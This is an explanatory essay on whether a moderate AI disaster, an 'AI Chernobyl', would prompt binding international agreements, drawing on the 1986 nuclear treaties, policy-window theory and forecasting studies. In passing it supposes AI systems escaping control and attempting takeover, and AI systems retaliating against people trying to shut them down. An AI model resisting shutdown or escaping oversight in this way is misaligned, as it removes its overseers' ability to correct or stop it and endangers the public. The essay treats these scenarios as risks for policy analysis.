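# The "AI Chernobyl" hope: whether a moderate AI disaster would bring about international agreements

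## The 1986 Chernobyl accident and the treaties that followed it

An "AI Chernobyl" is a disaster caused by artificial intelligence that is large enough to shock governments but small enough to recover from. The name refers to the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded in April 1986. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. People who use the phrase usually have this sequence of accident and treaties in mind.

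The wider term in the debate is "warning shot", which means an event that reveals a larger future danger without being that danger. A warning shot may hurt nobody, as when a system evades its controls during a test, whereas an AI Chernobyl by definition does serious damage. Much of the worry behind both terms concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. A disaster could also begin with a terrorist using a system that does exactly what he asks. A binding agreement is a treaty that creates legal duties for the states that join it, unlike declarations, action plans and voluntary accords. The declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in the UK was not binding.

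The hope for an "AI Chernobyl" assumes that many politicians find AI's gravest risks abstract or far-fetched, so argument alone persuades few of them. On this view, a disaster that everyone can see would make the danger concrete, and the urgency would lead governments to set aside the rivalries that normally block a treaty. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, sets out this reasoning and then tests it against history, with Chernobyl as the main case in its favour. Critics object that the first serious AI disaster may be one from which nobody recovers. It may also divide states, for instance because each suspects the other of causing it. Or it may come too late, after the technology has spread to so many states, firms and individuals that no agreement among governments can reverse the spread.

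### The accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and its core melted down. Radioactive material drifted across Europe, from Belarus and Ukraine to Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government gave its neighbours no warning. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, measured unusually high radiation, and Moscow acknowledged an accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. Even then, Soviet leaders played down its severity and claimed to have the situation under control, according to The Option Space. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke about it in public on 14 May, after 18 days of silence (TIME, *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*).

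Soviet officials blamed the delay on ignorance. In a later account published by the Gorbachev Foundation, Gorbachev recalled hearing by telephone at five in the morning on 26 April that the plant had suffered a major accident and a fire but that the reactor was intact. He wrote that the leadership did not realize until that evening that the reactor had exploded. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, likewise told the treaty conference in September that officials had failed to understand the scale of the accident or to foresee that contamination would spread abroad. This may well be true of the first day, but it does much less to explain the following weeks, or why a full Soviet account did not come until 25 August.

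The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990, according to The Option Space. The Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) that the accident had killed 31 plant workers and firefighters by late September, and that West European governments put their own losses, mostly contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Hans Blix spoke to the UN General Assembly that November (*Provisional Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fifth Meeting*, 1986) as director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. He put radiation deaths at about 30, against press reports of several thousand, and left the long-term effects of low-level radiation to later studies. By then, two undamaged units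 at Chernobyl were generating electricity again.

The Soviet state recovered, even if the people who lost their homes did not, and in that sense Chernobyl fits the definition that AI writers have taken from it. It fits the definition of a warning shot less well. The Option Space concedes that nuclear accidents arguably do not get much worse than this one, and if so, Chernobyl did not warn of a larger danger.

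### From proposal to law in six months

A treaty passes through several stages before it becomes binding, and the 1986 conventions (treaties among many states) went through them unusually fast.

In a speech on 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, with a system for reporting reactor accidents. A US embassy cable lists this first among his four proposals (Reagan Library, *Chernobyl' Update*, 1986). The White House responded the same day, rejecting Gorbachev's accusations against the United States but strongly supporting work on prompt reporting (Reagan Library, 1986). Austria's chancellor called for two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Gorbachev also wrote to Blix, raising the idea of a special convention or conventions and calling the IAEA the "chief link" in the new system. The agency circulated this letter to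 its members (*Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Central Committee*).

The agency's Board of Governors, its executive body, decided on 21 May to call a drafting meeting. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus, according to the board's report, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (IAEA, 1986).

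The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted both conventions at a special session on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The 94 delegations present agreed by consensus. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind any state. A signature usually does not bind a state either, but signals that it intends to join. Fifty states signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

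A state takes on a treaty's duties when it formally consents to them, usually by ratification and often after a vote in the national legislature. Both conventions needed the approval of the US Senate. A state that did not sign in time can accede later, with the same effect. The duties become binding only when the treaty enters into force, and each treaty specifies how many states must consent first. According to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an unofficial copy of the first treaty, that convention needed the consent of only three states and would enter into force thirty days later. The text also lets a state consent by signature alone. Three states consented on the day the convention opened for signature, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986.

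A treaty that needs the consent of only three states can enter into force quickly, but at first it may bind only those three. Each state that joins later is bound thirty days after it consents, and any party may leave on a year's notice. Most countries with working nuclear plants promised to observe the notification convention until it bound them. The assistance convention required new legislation in many countries and took longer, entering into force on 26 February 1987.

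### What the two conventions require, and what they leave out

Under the Early Notification Convention, a state where a nuclear accident happens must "forthwith" inform the IAEA and the states that the accident may affect. It must then give those states the data they need to protect their people: the time and place, the cause as far as it is known, what was released and how much, the weather, and the protective measures it is taking. These duties apply only if the release has crossed or could cross a border and could be significant for radiological safety in another state. States may report other nuclear accidents but do not have to.

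Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, states are to tell the agency in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could offer. Each state decides whether to meet a request for help and on what terms.

Several governments had wanted countries to report more kinds of accidents. The Netherlands asked members to report, voluntarily, any accident that needed an emergency response outside the plant, whether or not it threatened a neighbour. Others wanted a duty to disclose accidents with nuclear weapons. The conference passed these proposals to the Board of Governors for later discussion, and the five nuclear-armed states instead offered a voluntary pledge on weapons accidents. Blix described the result as "the common denominator that was achievable today." A country that has an accident can insist that other governments keep the information it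 shares confidential.

Enforcement is weak. The notification convention provides for no inspections or penalties. If two parties disagree about its meaning and cannot settle the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may exempt itself from both procedures when it joins. The conventions also did not settle who pays for damage. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensating Western countries, arguing that their food restrictions had been unnecessary and that international law had no mechanism for deciding liability.

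Neither convention regulated the safety of reactors, which is the most important point for anyone drawing a lesson for AI. The Soviet Union chose its own modifications to its Chernobyl-type reactors, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the IAEA's panel of experts could not fully confirm that they worked. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, told the special session that states needed common safety standards and ways to make sure plants met them. He wanted the IAEA to inspect plants for safety as it already inspected them for diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and he called the two conventions a first step, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). The consensus at the session was more cautious, leaving each country responsible for its own nuclear safety. IAEA visits to review plant operations stayed voluntary, although Blix planned to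 increase them from three a year to about twelve in 1987.

The notification duty may have changed Soviet behaviour a little. Blix told the General Assembly that Moscow had immediately reported an accident that autumn on one of its nuclear submarines in the Atlantic, "in the spirit of the Convention". This is a single case, and an accident in the open ocean would have been hard to hide anyway.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

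A treaty covering the plants themselves took much longer. Work on it began after an IAEA conference in September 1991, by which time the fall of communism had exposed the condition of ageing reactors in the former Soviet bloc. Experts held seven drafting meetings between May 1992 and February 1994. On 17 June 1994, eight years after the accident, 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force on 24 October 1996. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety*, it needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, far more than the 1986 conventions, and 17 had to come from states with at least one reactor that had been started up.

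The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets out general principles and leaves out technical detail, as its drafters agreed early on. Parties must have a national regulator, license their plants, assess plant safety before construction and throughout operation, and prepare emergency plans. The convention neither prescribes nor bans any reactor design. Its article on existing plants comes closest to a ban. A state must urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements to an unsafe plant, and if it cannot bring the plant up to standard, it should carry out plans to shut it down. However, the timing of the shutdown may take account of the country's energy supply and the social and economic cost, which gives a reluctant government considerable room to delay.

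The convention relies mainly on peer review. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the others send questions, and all of them discuss the reports at meetings that should take place at least every three years. The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls this process non-coercive and the treaty an "incentive" convention. The agency is confident that the reviews have made plants safer. Its reasons, such as self-assessment and the sharing of good practice, are plausible, but they describe how the process works and do not measure its effect.

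The table compares the three treaties. The party counts for the 1986 conventions are undated and come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and its companion entry on assistance. The count for the later treaty is from the IAEA and dates from December 2025.

| Treaty | Adoption | Entry into force | Time from accident to entry into force | Parties | Main duty |
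|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 6 months | 136 | Warn others of an accident that may cross a border |
| Assistance Convention | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 10 months | 131 | List available help; decide case by case whether to give it |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 June 1994 | 24 October 1996 | 10 years 6 months | 98 | Regulate plants nationally; submit reports for peer review |

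### Why the first two treaties came so quickly

Fallout landed on farms in other countries, so governments that had no part in running Chernobyl had losses of their own and a grievance about the Soviet silence. Nobody could seriously dispute where the radiation came from, since its signature pointed to a Soviet reactor. The cause of the explosion was still unclear, but that mattered less, because countries can agree to warn and help their neighbours without agreeing on why an accident happened. The experts finished both texts on 15 August, ten days before Soviet specialists gave their full account. A treaty on how to build reactors would have needed an agreed cause, and Blix told the General Assembly that binding uniform norms were a complex question because reactor types and sites differ.

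The IAEA gave the governments somewhere to meet. The Soviet Union was already a member, and according to The Option Space, Moscow would probably not have come as readily to a conference that Western states had convened from scratch. The agency also had most of the content already. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes the plan it had maintained since 1959 for helping members after radiation accidents, and the guidelines it had issued on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1985. The Soviet Union had helped to write the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention. In the summer of 1986, the drafters mostly had to make existing guidelines legally binding. When a reporter asked what difference the treaty would have made in April, Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

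The agency alone was not enough. It also existed in 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident happened in the United States, and in 2011, when the Fukushima plant in Japan failed, but neither accident produced binding conventions within months. In 1986, Soviet politics were opening up under Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost* (openness), and the government at fault was proposing the remedy. Political scientists call a short period like this a policy window, when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

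The treaties were also easy to accept because they required little of a government until an accident happened. They served an interest that nearly all the delegations shared in keeping nuclear power going. Speakers at the special session stressed that the agreements would help restore public confidence in it, and Blix told reporters that he saw "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's 113 members. Many of those governments would have opposed a treaty that required states to close reactors or stop building them.

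## Who hopes for or expects an "AI Chernobyl", and what each claims

People have argued about whether there will ever be a clear alarm about AI since at least 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can match people at almost every kind of mental work.

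Yudkowsky's essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so 10 per cent of the time. People look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, and when everyone is trying to look calm, nobody moves. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving the building. He expected no equivalent for AGI. There would be signs, but experts could always argue about them, so it would never be plainly acceptable to act.

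Yudkowsky was writing about how people would recognise that AGI was near, and a disaster would be much harder to ignore than a research result. People who count on an "AI Chernobyl" are in effect betting that enough damage would serve as the alarm he said was missing. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, discussed this possibility as "warning shots". In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later became known for his AI forecasts, asked there which warning shots were most plausible. His example was an AI that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. He doubted that this would happen, because he thought few systems would be dangerous enough to scare governments and still weak enough to fail. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, questioned Yudkowsky's account, arguing that groups have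 other ways of coming to act on danger. Another objection is that governments would argue over the meaning of a disaster as they do over any other evidence.

By 2025 people were invoking Chernobyl to make four different claims about a possible AI disaster. Some predict that governments will do nothing serious until a disaster forces them to. Some go further and hope for a disaster, because they expect something worse without one. Others warn of a disaster to persuade governments to act before it happens. A fourth group argues for preparing workable plans that officials can use when a disaster comes. One person can hold several of these views, and press reports tend not to distinguish them.

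### Stuart Russell's story about an AI executive

The plainest expression of hope comes from the unnamed head of a leading AI company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has repeatedly described their private conversation.

An early version appeared in September 2025, when Daniel Faggella interviewed Russell for The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* (2025), which The AI in Business Podcast reran two weeks later as *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025). One of the speakers recalls a recent talk with a founder whose best-case scenario was "a Chernobyl-sized disaster", because it would make the government take the matter seriously. The published quotations don't name the speakers, but the story matches the one Russell has told since. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who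 Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), released on 4 December, Russell said an executive foresaw either a Chernobyl-scale disaster that would force governments to regulate, or a much worse loss of control.

Damian Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* gives the fullest account of the executive's view. According to Russell, the executive sees an arms race that no company can leave and only governments can stop. He does not expect governments to stop it without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster", so he considers such an event "the best we can hope for". Russell added that the company would replace the executive if he tried to slow down.

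Russell told the story again in New Delhi in February 2026, at a summit run by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* opens by presenting as Russell's own opinion that only a disaster of this size could jolt world leaders into action, but in the remarks it quotes, he attributes that opinion to the executive. Russell asked governments to recognise the risks early and to set acceptable levels for each of them. In the same city that month, he told the news agency AFP that he believed every head of a major AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally". He did not mention such a disaster in that interview, which Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*.

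All of this is second-hand. Russell has not named the executive, so nobody outside the conversation can check the wording or tell whether the remark was a considered forecast or a bitter joke. Russell also campaigns for regulation, and the story helps his cause. But his account stays much the same from one telling to the next, and the part about feeling trapped fits the public actions of company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in September 2026 Amodei asked for a slowdown. Neither has publicly wished for a disaster, so their public statements don't confirm that part of the story.

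In each version, the executive is said to expect governments to respond by regulating AI companies, but he does not predict a treaty. A disaster could lead several countries to pass strict national laws without any binding agreement between them.

### The disasters Russell has in mind

Russell gave Whitworth four examples of what a "Chernobyl-scale" event might look like:

- a coordinated trading attack on financial markets that causes a global recession
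- cyberattacks that bring down communications around the world
- a war or civil conflict that starts because someone has manipulated public opinion
- a small engineered pandemic

He thought each could begin in two ways. People might use AI to cause it, or AI systems might cause it themselves, as a retaliatory warning to humans who were trying to shut them down. If people misused AI, the government would have a culprit to catch, and officials might conclude that they need to keep powerful systems away from criminals. If an AI system retaliated, the system itself would be the culprit, and it would already be able to resist its operators on a large scale. That comes close to the much worse loss of control that the executive hoped an early disaster would prevent.

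Russell estimates that such a disaster would cause thousands to millions of deaths, including those from economic collapse, and several hundred billion to trillions of dollars in damage. The upper end of that range is closer to a major war or pandemic than to Chernobyl, even if Chernobyl's toll includes the disputed later cancers as well as the 30 or so early deaths. The phrase "Chernobyl-scale" therefore makes these events sound more moderate than they would be.

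Russell has also placed hopes on a collapse of the AI investment boom. He told Whitworth that he saw a 75 per cent chance of one, and hoped the world would use the resulting decade of respite to move to safer designs. In the Diary Of A CEO interview he urged listeners to contact their political representatives, because officials hear mostly from well-funded technology companies. Both remarks suggest he tells the executive's story as a warning.

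### Finkel, Friedman and others

Alan Finkel, an engineer and former chief scientist of Australia, came closer to expressing this hope himself. He wrote his article in September 2026, the week the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington, and Formosa Deportiva republished it. He argued that if governments wait, something serious will happen, and with luck it will be "bad enough to shock governments and industry into action" without being catastrophic. His examples were a power blackout across one or more states, a week in which banks block withdrawals, and a deliberate overload of the internet.

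Finkel hopes that a disaster, if one has to come, will be of a useful size, but he says it would be much better to act first. He wants governments to require safety rules by law, and the United States and China to collaborate on an international agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. His examples are far milder than Russell's, which makes them easier to survive but also easier to ignore. A week without access to a bank account would cause real hardship, but it is not obvious that it would lead rival governments to sign a treaty. Ordinary cyberattacks and software faults have already caused smaller disruptions of the same kind.

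The columnist Thomas Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, also written just before the summit, agrees that a disaster would prompt action. He expects it would make "all the key players" do things they had never imagined, but he worries that they would have to improvise in the middle of the crisis. He wants the United States and China to start by jointly defending water systems, power grids and the internet, though he thinks they trust each other so little that deep collaboration would take a miracle. He compares such a disaster to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19. Experts had prepared for such events in theory, he writes, but few people had really imagined them.

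Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (May 2026) discusses the use of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. It warns of a "Chernobyl moment" that would show people, too late to be of much use, that they should have drawn up shared rules.

What people expect to follow an AI disaster depends partly on which past disaster they compare it to. After Chernobyl, governments kept nuclear power and agreed to warn and help one another. The burning of the German airship Hindenburg in 1937 ended passenger travel by airship without a treaty. Faggella's conversation with Russell includes a similar fable, in which an airline industry breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers, and the breeders eventually see that their technology can never be safe. Someone who expects an AI disaster to resemble the Hindenburg expects people to abandon a way of building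 AI. That is a far larger change than an agreement to report accidents, and companies and governments that depend on AI would resist it much more.

### Those who argue for readiness

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a more patient strategy. He writes that when AI's effects were still hard to see, his company and many other safety advocates pushed for measures that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future" or show what was coming, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on jobs. He concedes that these were not enough but says they felt like all that was possible. Amodei now thinks the evidence of AI's power and risks has become undeniable, citing mainly one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview. If he is right, demonstrations of what AI can do may persuade people without a disaster, although he also has a commercial interest in people believing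 that his models are powerful.

This strategy needs what political scientists call "policy entrepreneurs", people who have a proposal ready and push it while a policy window is open. The Option Space treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a mild warning shot, because it gained 100 million users in two months and made AI's abilities obvious to politicians. People who already had proposals used the moment well. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, and legislators amended the European Union's AI Act, but agreements between states went no further than declarations. The newsletter therefore recommends building institutions and political support before any crisis, and learning from smaller incidents.

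The Jakarta Post's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (2026) presents a stronger version, in which "preparation must precede certainty". It argues that by the time anyone could confirm that AI had become an independent actor, AI would be so deeply woven into finance, telecommunications, defence and health care that switching it off would itself be a rupture for civilisation. It notes that people buy insurance and write pandemic plans on the same principle. The argument is a reason to prepare, but also to doubt the Chernobyl hope, since it implies that proof could come too late for governments to act on it without doing serious harm.

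### The strongest case for expecting that only a disaster will work

Recent political events support the prediction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over his fears about AI. Days later Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of theirs, backed him. Finkel recounts that Donald Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax and calls to slow down a plot that would help China. Few witnesses could be more credible than people who build the technology and are speaking against their own commercial interest. If a president can dismiss them, another report or open letter is unlikely to change his mind, but he could not easily dismiss a blackout or an epidemic in his own country.

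The second part of the case is about competition. On the page for its interview, The Trajectory compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. If one company halts work on its most advanced systems, its rivals continue, investors move their money or remove the chief executive, and the dangerous system appears anyway, perhaps a few months later. A speaker in the Faggella interview says that, as a founder who fears the technology sees it, he can either build it and have a short time of glory before it destroys him, or refuse and spend the same time ashamed while someone else builds it. No company can escape this alone, so the way out has to be a rule that binds them all, which only governments can impose.

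Together, these claims can turn the prediction of a disaster into a hope for one. If companies cannot stop themselves, governments will not stop them until something terrible happens, and an uncontrolled race ends in a far larger catastrophe, then an early, limited disaster is the better of the two futures. A disaster that kills one million people costs about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. In expected lives, it would be worth having if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Whitworth reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 per cent, and that Amodei put it at 25 per cent. If the risk is that high, even a slight improvement in regulation would seem to justify the deaths, leaving aside whether anyone has the right to wish for them.

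The weakest part of the case is the claim that governments will not act without a disaster. Russell told Whitworth that China already requires companies to submit AI systems to rigorous government testing, and that many countries are recognising the danger, with the United States "to some extent" the odd one out. The refusal to act is thus largely American, and a change of president or of public mood might end it. Still, a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading companies. The Option Space also notes that states negotiated the treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there, although it says this will probably be harder for AI because of the rivalry and domestic polarisation around it.

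The arithmetic also depends on the disaster lowering the later risk. The executive in Russell's account considers a disaster that leads to regulation and a loss of control with no earlier disaster. He leaves out a disaster that kills many people but changes little, or one that convinces each government to build its own systems faster. In those cases, a million people would die and the larger danger would remain or grow.

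## The steps from a disaster to a treaty that works

An early disaster can lower later risk through a treaty only if several steps happen first, and each step can fail for its own reasons.

### Kingdon's theory of policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of why governments suddenly act on problems they have neglected for years. In the 1980s, after studying health and transport policy in Washington, he described three largely independent "streams" in politics. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem, often because of a shocking statistic, dramatic event or obvious failure. In the solution stream, experts work out feasible and affordable proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of the public mood, changes of leadership and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet,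 governments have a chance to act, usually a brief one, which Kingdon called a "policy window".

A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, but it cannot produce a workable proposal, and officials in a hurry tend to take whatever someone has already drafted. This is why policy entrepreneurs matter so much in Kingdon's theory. They have a proposal ready, and they tell officials what the event means, which is rarely obvious.

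The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 helped some measures pass but not others. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. According to the forecasting platform Metaculus, the letter gathered over 25,000 signatures in five weeks, and senior White House officials met AI leaders to discuss the risks. The measures that went through were already drafted or needed few resources. European legislators already had a draft AI Act to change, and the new safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, needed little more than a budget and some staff. Governments have held more summits since the one at Bletchley Park, but none has produced a binding agreement.

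Kingdon's theory suggests two reasons. AI had no equivalent of the IAEA, whose existing guidelines lawyers could turn into legal duties over one summer. The politics were also mixed, because most people saw ChatGPT as a useful product and governments saw a technology they wanted to lead in.

A treaty also needs policy windows to open in several capitals at about the same time, a problem Kingdon did not have to consider because he was studying a single government. If a disaster frightened Chinese leaders but American leaders blamed it on a foreign enemy, a window would open only in Beijing.

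### Five steps, and what they multiply to

The hope for an AI Chernobyl can be written as a chain of five claims:

1. A serious AI disaster happens before any irreversible one.
2. That disaster is moderate, as an AI Chernobyl is by definition.
3. Governments read it as a sign of a wider danger from AI, and not just as a crime, a software fault or an enemy attack.
4. The states that matter adopt a binding agreement in response.
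5. The agreement works in time. It enters into force, covers the dangerous activity and changes what companies and governments do before something worse happens.

Chernobyl led to international agreements within five months. Whether they met the last step, a treaty that works, depends on what they were for. If a second reactor had been about to explode in 1988, the 1986 conventions would have helped people shelter from the fallout but would not have helped prevent the explosion.

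The chance given to each step assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of the whole chain is the product of the five. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the multiplication.

| Chance given to every step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

Even if each step is more likely than not, with a probability of 0.6, the chain would fail about eleven times out of twelve. For the chain to have an even chance of succeeding, each step would need a probability of about 0.87.

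One fair objection is that anyone can make an outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. A step therefore belongs in the chain only if a disaster could not lead to a working treaty without it, and all five seem to pass that test. The chain also covers only one route to a treaty. Governments might reach a good agreement without a disaster, so a low probability here is a reason not to rely on a disaster, not a forecast that there will be no treaty.

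### Which step matters most

Because the chances of the steps are multiplied together, the total can never be higher than the chance of the least likely step, and a given increase raises the total most at that step. Suppose the five chances, again invented, are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, where 0.2 is the chance that a binding agreement is adopted. The total is 3.4 per cent. Raising the chance that a serious disaster comes before an irreversible one from 0.8 to 1 would increase the total only to 4.2 per cent. Raising the chance of adoption by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.4, would double the total to 6.7 per cent.

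Adoption may be the step most likely to fail, since many past disasters have not led to a treaty. It is also one of the steps that diplomats and funders can influence. Before a disaster, people can draft a treaty, build a body that rival governments trust to host the talks, and work out how investigators would establish that an AI system was to blame.

### Repeated incidents and linked steps

The example so far assumes one disaster, but there may be several. If there were three, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of leading to a working treaty, the chance that at least one would lead to one is about 22 per cent.

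The real gain is probably smaller, because the attempts would not be independent. The rivalries that blocked a treaty after one incident would probably remain after the next, and people get used to repeated incidents. Each failed attempt also takes time, which lowers the chance that a later agreement works before something worse happens.

An incident that produces no treaty can still leave something useful behind. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute whose experts inspected member plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, plant operators around the world copied it when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A small AI incident could likewise produce an inspection method or a group of trusted experts for governments to use after a larger one.

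The overall chance is also higher when the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world is equally likely to be cooperative, where every step has a chance of 0.9, or hostile, where every step has a chance of 0.3. The average for each step is still 0.6, but the chance that all of them succeed is now about 30 per cent instead of 8, and nearly all of it comes from the cooperative world. Someone who guessed 0.6 for every step would miss this, because each success is evidence that the world is cooperative. The chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, therefore rises from 0.6 at the first to about 0.89 at the last.

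Some steps make others less likely, however. A disaster small enough to recover from easily is also easier to ignore, so governments may be less likely to see a wider danger in it. Governments can agree quickly on a treaty that requires little of them, as they did in 1986, but such a treaty is less likely to prevent the next disaster. Whether these conflicts outweigh the effect of a cooperative world is a matter of judgement, so multiplying five separate guesses could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

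### The choice is between preparing and waiting

Diplomats and funders must decide whether to prepare now or wait, without knowing whether a disaster will happen. People who discuss the "AI Chernobyl" hope often ask whether a treaty is more likely with a disaster than without one. Even if it is, that is little help to diplomats and funders, who can't choose whether a disaster happens.

The next table continues the invented example in which every step has a chance of 0.6. A moderate disaster then comes first in 36 per cent of cases, and a working agreement follows in 22 per cent of those. The table adds the assumption that preparation raises the chances that an agreement is adopted and that it works in time to 0.8 each. It also assumes that without a moderate disaster, the chance of a working agreement is 2 per cent for those who wait and 10 per cent for those who prepare.

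| | If a moderate disaster comes first (36%) | If it does not (64%) | Overall chance of a working agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 22% | 2% | 9% |
| Prepare now | 38% | 10% | 20% |

With these numbers, a disaster makes an agreement much more likely. Preparing is still better in both columns, so the choice doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is. The second column also includes worlds where the first serious disaster is irreversible, and in those worlds only an agreement made beforehand could help.

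The case for waiting has to rest on drawbacks of acting early that the table leaves out. Early talks might produce weak rules that are hard to change later, or campaigners might lose credibility by giving warnings that nobody heeds. Governments will also know more about what to regulate after something has gone wrong. These concerns are valid, but they mostly affect which preparations are worthwhile. Flexible ones, such as a draft text that negotiators can revise, avoid most of the problem.

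### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two studies with estimates about warning shots. The earlier one, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 among 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "concerned" experts and eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term predictions). By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. They differed partly because sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

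The researchers asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and what they would then think of the risk. They defined a warning shot as an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. "Escalating warning shots" meant one event with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by another with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The table gives each group's median answers. "Risk" is the chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the other answers.

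| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 17% | 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten-minute forecast) | 9% | 0.2% | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.30% / 0.10% |
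| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

These figures combine two effects. A disaster would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, which raises the estimate, and it might also provoke a response that makes the world safer, which lowers it. The hope depends only on the second effect, but Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took everything into account. So although both groups would usually be more worried after a warning shot, we can't tell from their answers whether the disaster itself would help.

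Estimates of the effect of escalating warning shots changed with the time people spent on the question. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes, their median estimate rose if the events happened, and when they spent about an hour, it fell. Individual answers on the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. The researchers also say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods.

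The row on a pause is the most relevant to whether countries would adopt an agreement. The concerned group's median forecasts made a warning shot more than three times as likely as an enforced pause. Even if every such pause came after a warning shot, those medians imply that at most about 29 per cent of warning shots would be followed by a pause. This upper limit is rough because the forecasts were made quickly, and a warning shot late in 2029 would leave no time for a pause before 2030. A pause also demands more than most agreements. The same group gave a 25 per cent chance to an intergovernmental body for AI safety standards that includes the United States and China.

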